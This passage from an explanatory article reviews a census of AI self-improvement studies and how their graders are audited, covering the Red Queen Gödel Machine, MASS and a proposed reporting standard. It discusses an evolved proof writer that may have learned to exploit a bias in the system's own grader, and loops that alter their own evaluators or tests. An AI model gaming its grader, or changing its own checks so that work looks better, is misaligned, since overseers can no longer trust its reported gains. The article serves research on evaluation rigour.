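The split into 65 verifiable and 25 other studies is therefore fairly reliable, but the breakdown by grader is much less so. The least reliable counts are the 14 systems that changed their evaluators and the 8 that did so without a fixed reference. Kappa may be low partly because few evaluators changed, but 73% agreement is still poor for such a count.

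In response, Chen and colleagues clarified their rules and recoded the affected items in every study, again with the assistant. They replaced the sampled studies' codes with the third reader's decisions. A separate blind coder checked the improver comparisons, but no human reviewed most of the other codes individually.

Of the 22 sampled studies that belong to the group of 90, 45% used separate test tasks and 14% had audited reruns, compared with 60% and 22% in the census as a whole. The human-coded 45% is probably nearer the truth, although a sample of 22 is compatible with anything from about 27% to 65%. The assistant's errors made studies look more rigorous in some respects and less rigorous in others. Across the 29 sampled studies that remained eligible, its first pass found separate test tasks in 66% and control runs with shuffled or uninformative feedback in 7%. The correct figures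 were 41% and 28%.

### A proof grader on its own panel

Two of the studies show how an audit's result can depend on the grader. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which agents and their evaluators improve together. Within each stage, one frozen evaluator grades all the agents. At the end of the stage, a new evaluator can replace it only if it scores higher on a fixed set of human or otherwise objective labels. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator to avoid mixing two standards.

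This is a sensible safeguard against a judge becoming more lenient over time. For mathematical proofs, the fixed set is human grades for answers to Olympiad problems. But as Chen and colleagues point out, a grader can do well on those answers and still misjudge proofs from an agent that has learned to write for that grader.

Iacob and colleagues evaluated the proof writers with a panel of three AI graders, one of which the system itself had evolved. The panel scored each proof from 0 to 7.

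| Proof writer | Mean score, all three graders | Mean score without the system's own grader |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved with a changing grader | 4.33 | 4.03 |
| Designed by people | 4.07 | 4.08 |
| Evolved with a fixed grader | 3.73 | 3.60 |

The evolved system leads the human-designed one by 0.26 points when its own grader is on the panel, but trails by 0.05 points when that grader is excluded. If the three graders count equally, the system's own grader must have given the evolved system about 4.9 and the human-designed one about 4.1.

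That gap could come from a bias in the evolved grader that the writer learned to exploit. It could also mean that the evolved grader gives high scores to good proofs that the others underrate, since it was the most accurate of the graders tested on the human-labelled set. Human grades for these proofs would show which explanation is right. The evidence for any lead was weak anyway, because each mean has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Even the full panel gave full marks to the human-designed system's proofs more often (55.0% compared with 48.3%).

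The same check has little effect on another of the system's results. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of the papers by the system's evolved paper writer and 21.8% of those by a writer evolved with a fixed reviewer. Without the system's own reviewer, the averages are about 44% and 26%, so that reviewer didn't create the lead. The other three reviewers still disagree widely, with one accepting 5% of the first writer's papers and another 86%. No human reviewed the papers, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence of the research's quality.

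In a programming study, Iacob and colleagues added an evolving code reviewer to a search that already used tests. The resulting agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a search without the reviewer. A judge's feedback can therefore help produce an improvement that executable tests confirm. However, Chen and colleagues found no audited reruns of the full loop in this study, so it is unclear how much the seven-point lead would vary between searches.

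### Judge-graded gains and flat tests

The other case is Multi-Agent Self-Supervision (MASS). *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests it on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. One model fills three roles: the agent carries out research tasks by dividing the work among copies of itself, the evaluator compares the results, and the optimiser rewrites the instructions for dividing the work. The researchers then train the model on its best-rated attempts and repeat the process with the trained version in all three roles.

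GPT-5.5 wrote 12 research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy, and the researchers kept three for testing. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each judged every comparison in the final results three times and took no part in the self-improvement loop. Excluding ties, the model's win rate against its untrained version was 53.9% after one cycle and 69.9% after two. But its scores fell on two programming benchmarks graded by execution, from about 37% to 35% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from about 63% to 61% on SWE-bench Verified.

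The flat results don't prove that the judges were wrong, because MASS trained on research tasks, and a model can get better at research without getting better at fixing software. Scores also rose on four public research benchmarks, though only slightly on some. But the large gain in win rate was measured on three tasks by two LLM judges, and one of the judges, GPT-5.5, had written the tasks. Its tasks and verdicts may reflect the same idea of good research, including any mistakes in that idea, even though it had no obvious reason to favour the trained model over the untrained one.

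Lee and colleagues also concluded that the model had become a better evaluator, because its agreement with the two outside judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude, rose from 73% to 93%. This shows that the model learned to judge more as they do, but whether it became more accurate depends on how accurate they are on these tasks.

MASS is also one of only four studies that properly test the improver. The untrained model did better with the trained optimiser's instructions than with its own in 64% of comparisons. This design separates the optimiser's contribution from the agent's. However, the same two judges graded the comparisons, so the result can still be affected by a weakness in their grading.

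### What to report about a grader

Chen and colleagues propose a reporting standard that links each claim to the evidence it needs. For each claim, researchers would describe the development signal, the audit, how they chose the reported checkpoint and the graders' roles. If a model judge scores the audit, they would explain how that judge is related to the system and to the development judge, and report how often it agrees with expert labels or an executable check of the same property. If the system's own evaluator is on the panel, they would report results with and without it, as Iacob and colleagues did for proofs.

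The agreement figure has to come from outputs produced after the loop has finished optimising. This is the most valuable part of the standard, because a judge that was accurate at the start may have become unreliable on the answers it helped to create. It is also the most expensive, because these outputs need new labels and open-ended answers may need an expert to label them.

A single agreement figure could still hide the problem. If a system is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the reference on 90% of answers. The share of wrong answers the judge accepts, measured for both the original and final systems, would be more informative, but the standard doesn't specifically ask for it.

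When a loop changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests, the standard requires researchers to record what changed, why, and who authorised it, with scores on a fixed reference before and after the change. They would also list human repairs to the system, since these matter to any claim that the system improved itself. In the robotics loop, people made about two repairs to the surrounding software for every skill change the loop accepted.

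Some controls are needed only for certain claims. A developer who claims only that the final system is better doesn't need to show that the loop is repeatable or run a control with shuffled feedback. The shuffled-feedback control becomes important when the loop has scored many candidates, because keeping the highest score can create a false gain even with an unbiased grader.

### Designs and outcomes

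A census of designs can't be used to estimate how many gains are false. Chen and colleagues recorded what the papers report, so researchers may have run a missing control and not reported it. They also didn't measure how much bias the development judge and the audit grader share in each study. The type of grader is only a rough guide to that, since human raters can share a judge's preference for long answers, and executable tests can have the same gap as the tests used in development.

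Only 26 of the 90 studies reported development and audit results that could be compared, and these comparisons are the closest the census comes to measuring outcomes. In 22 of the 26 (85%), some development gain carried over only partly or not at all. This share isn't a failure rate, because researchers may be more likely to report both results when they differ, and some of the differences concern a rival method or a version that the researchers had already rejected. The assistant and the human coder also agreed on this item only 70% of the time.

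A carefully designed study can also produce a disappointing result. The paper on AIDE², a system that improves AI research agents, compared an evolved agent with a human-designed one as improvers, running each three times from the same starting point. The two groups of runs finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and the paper calls the result inconclusive.
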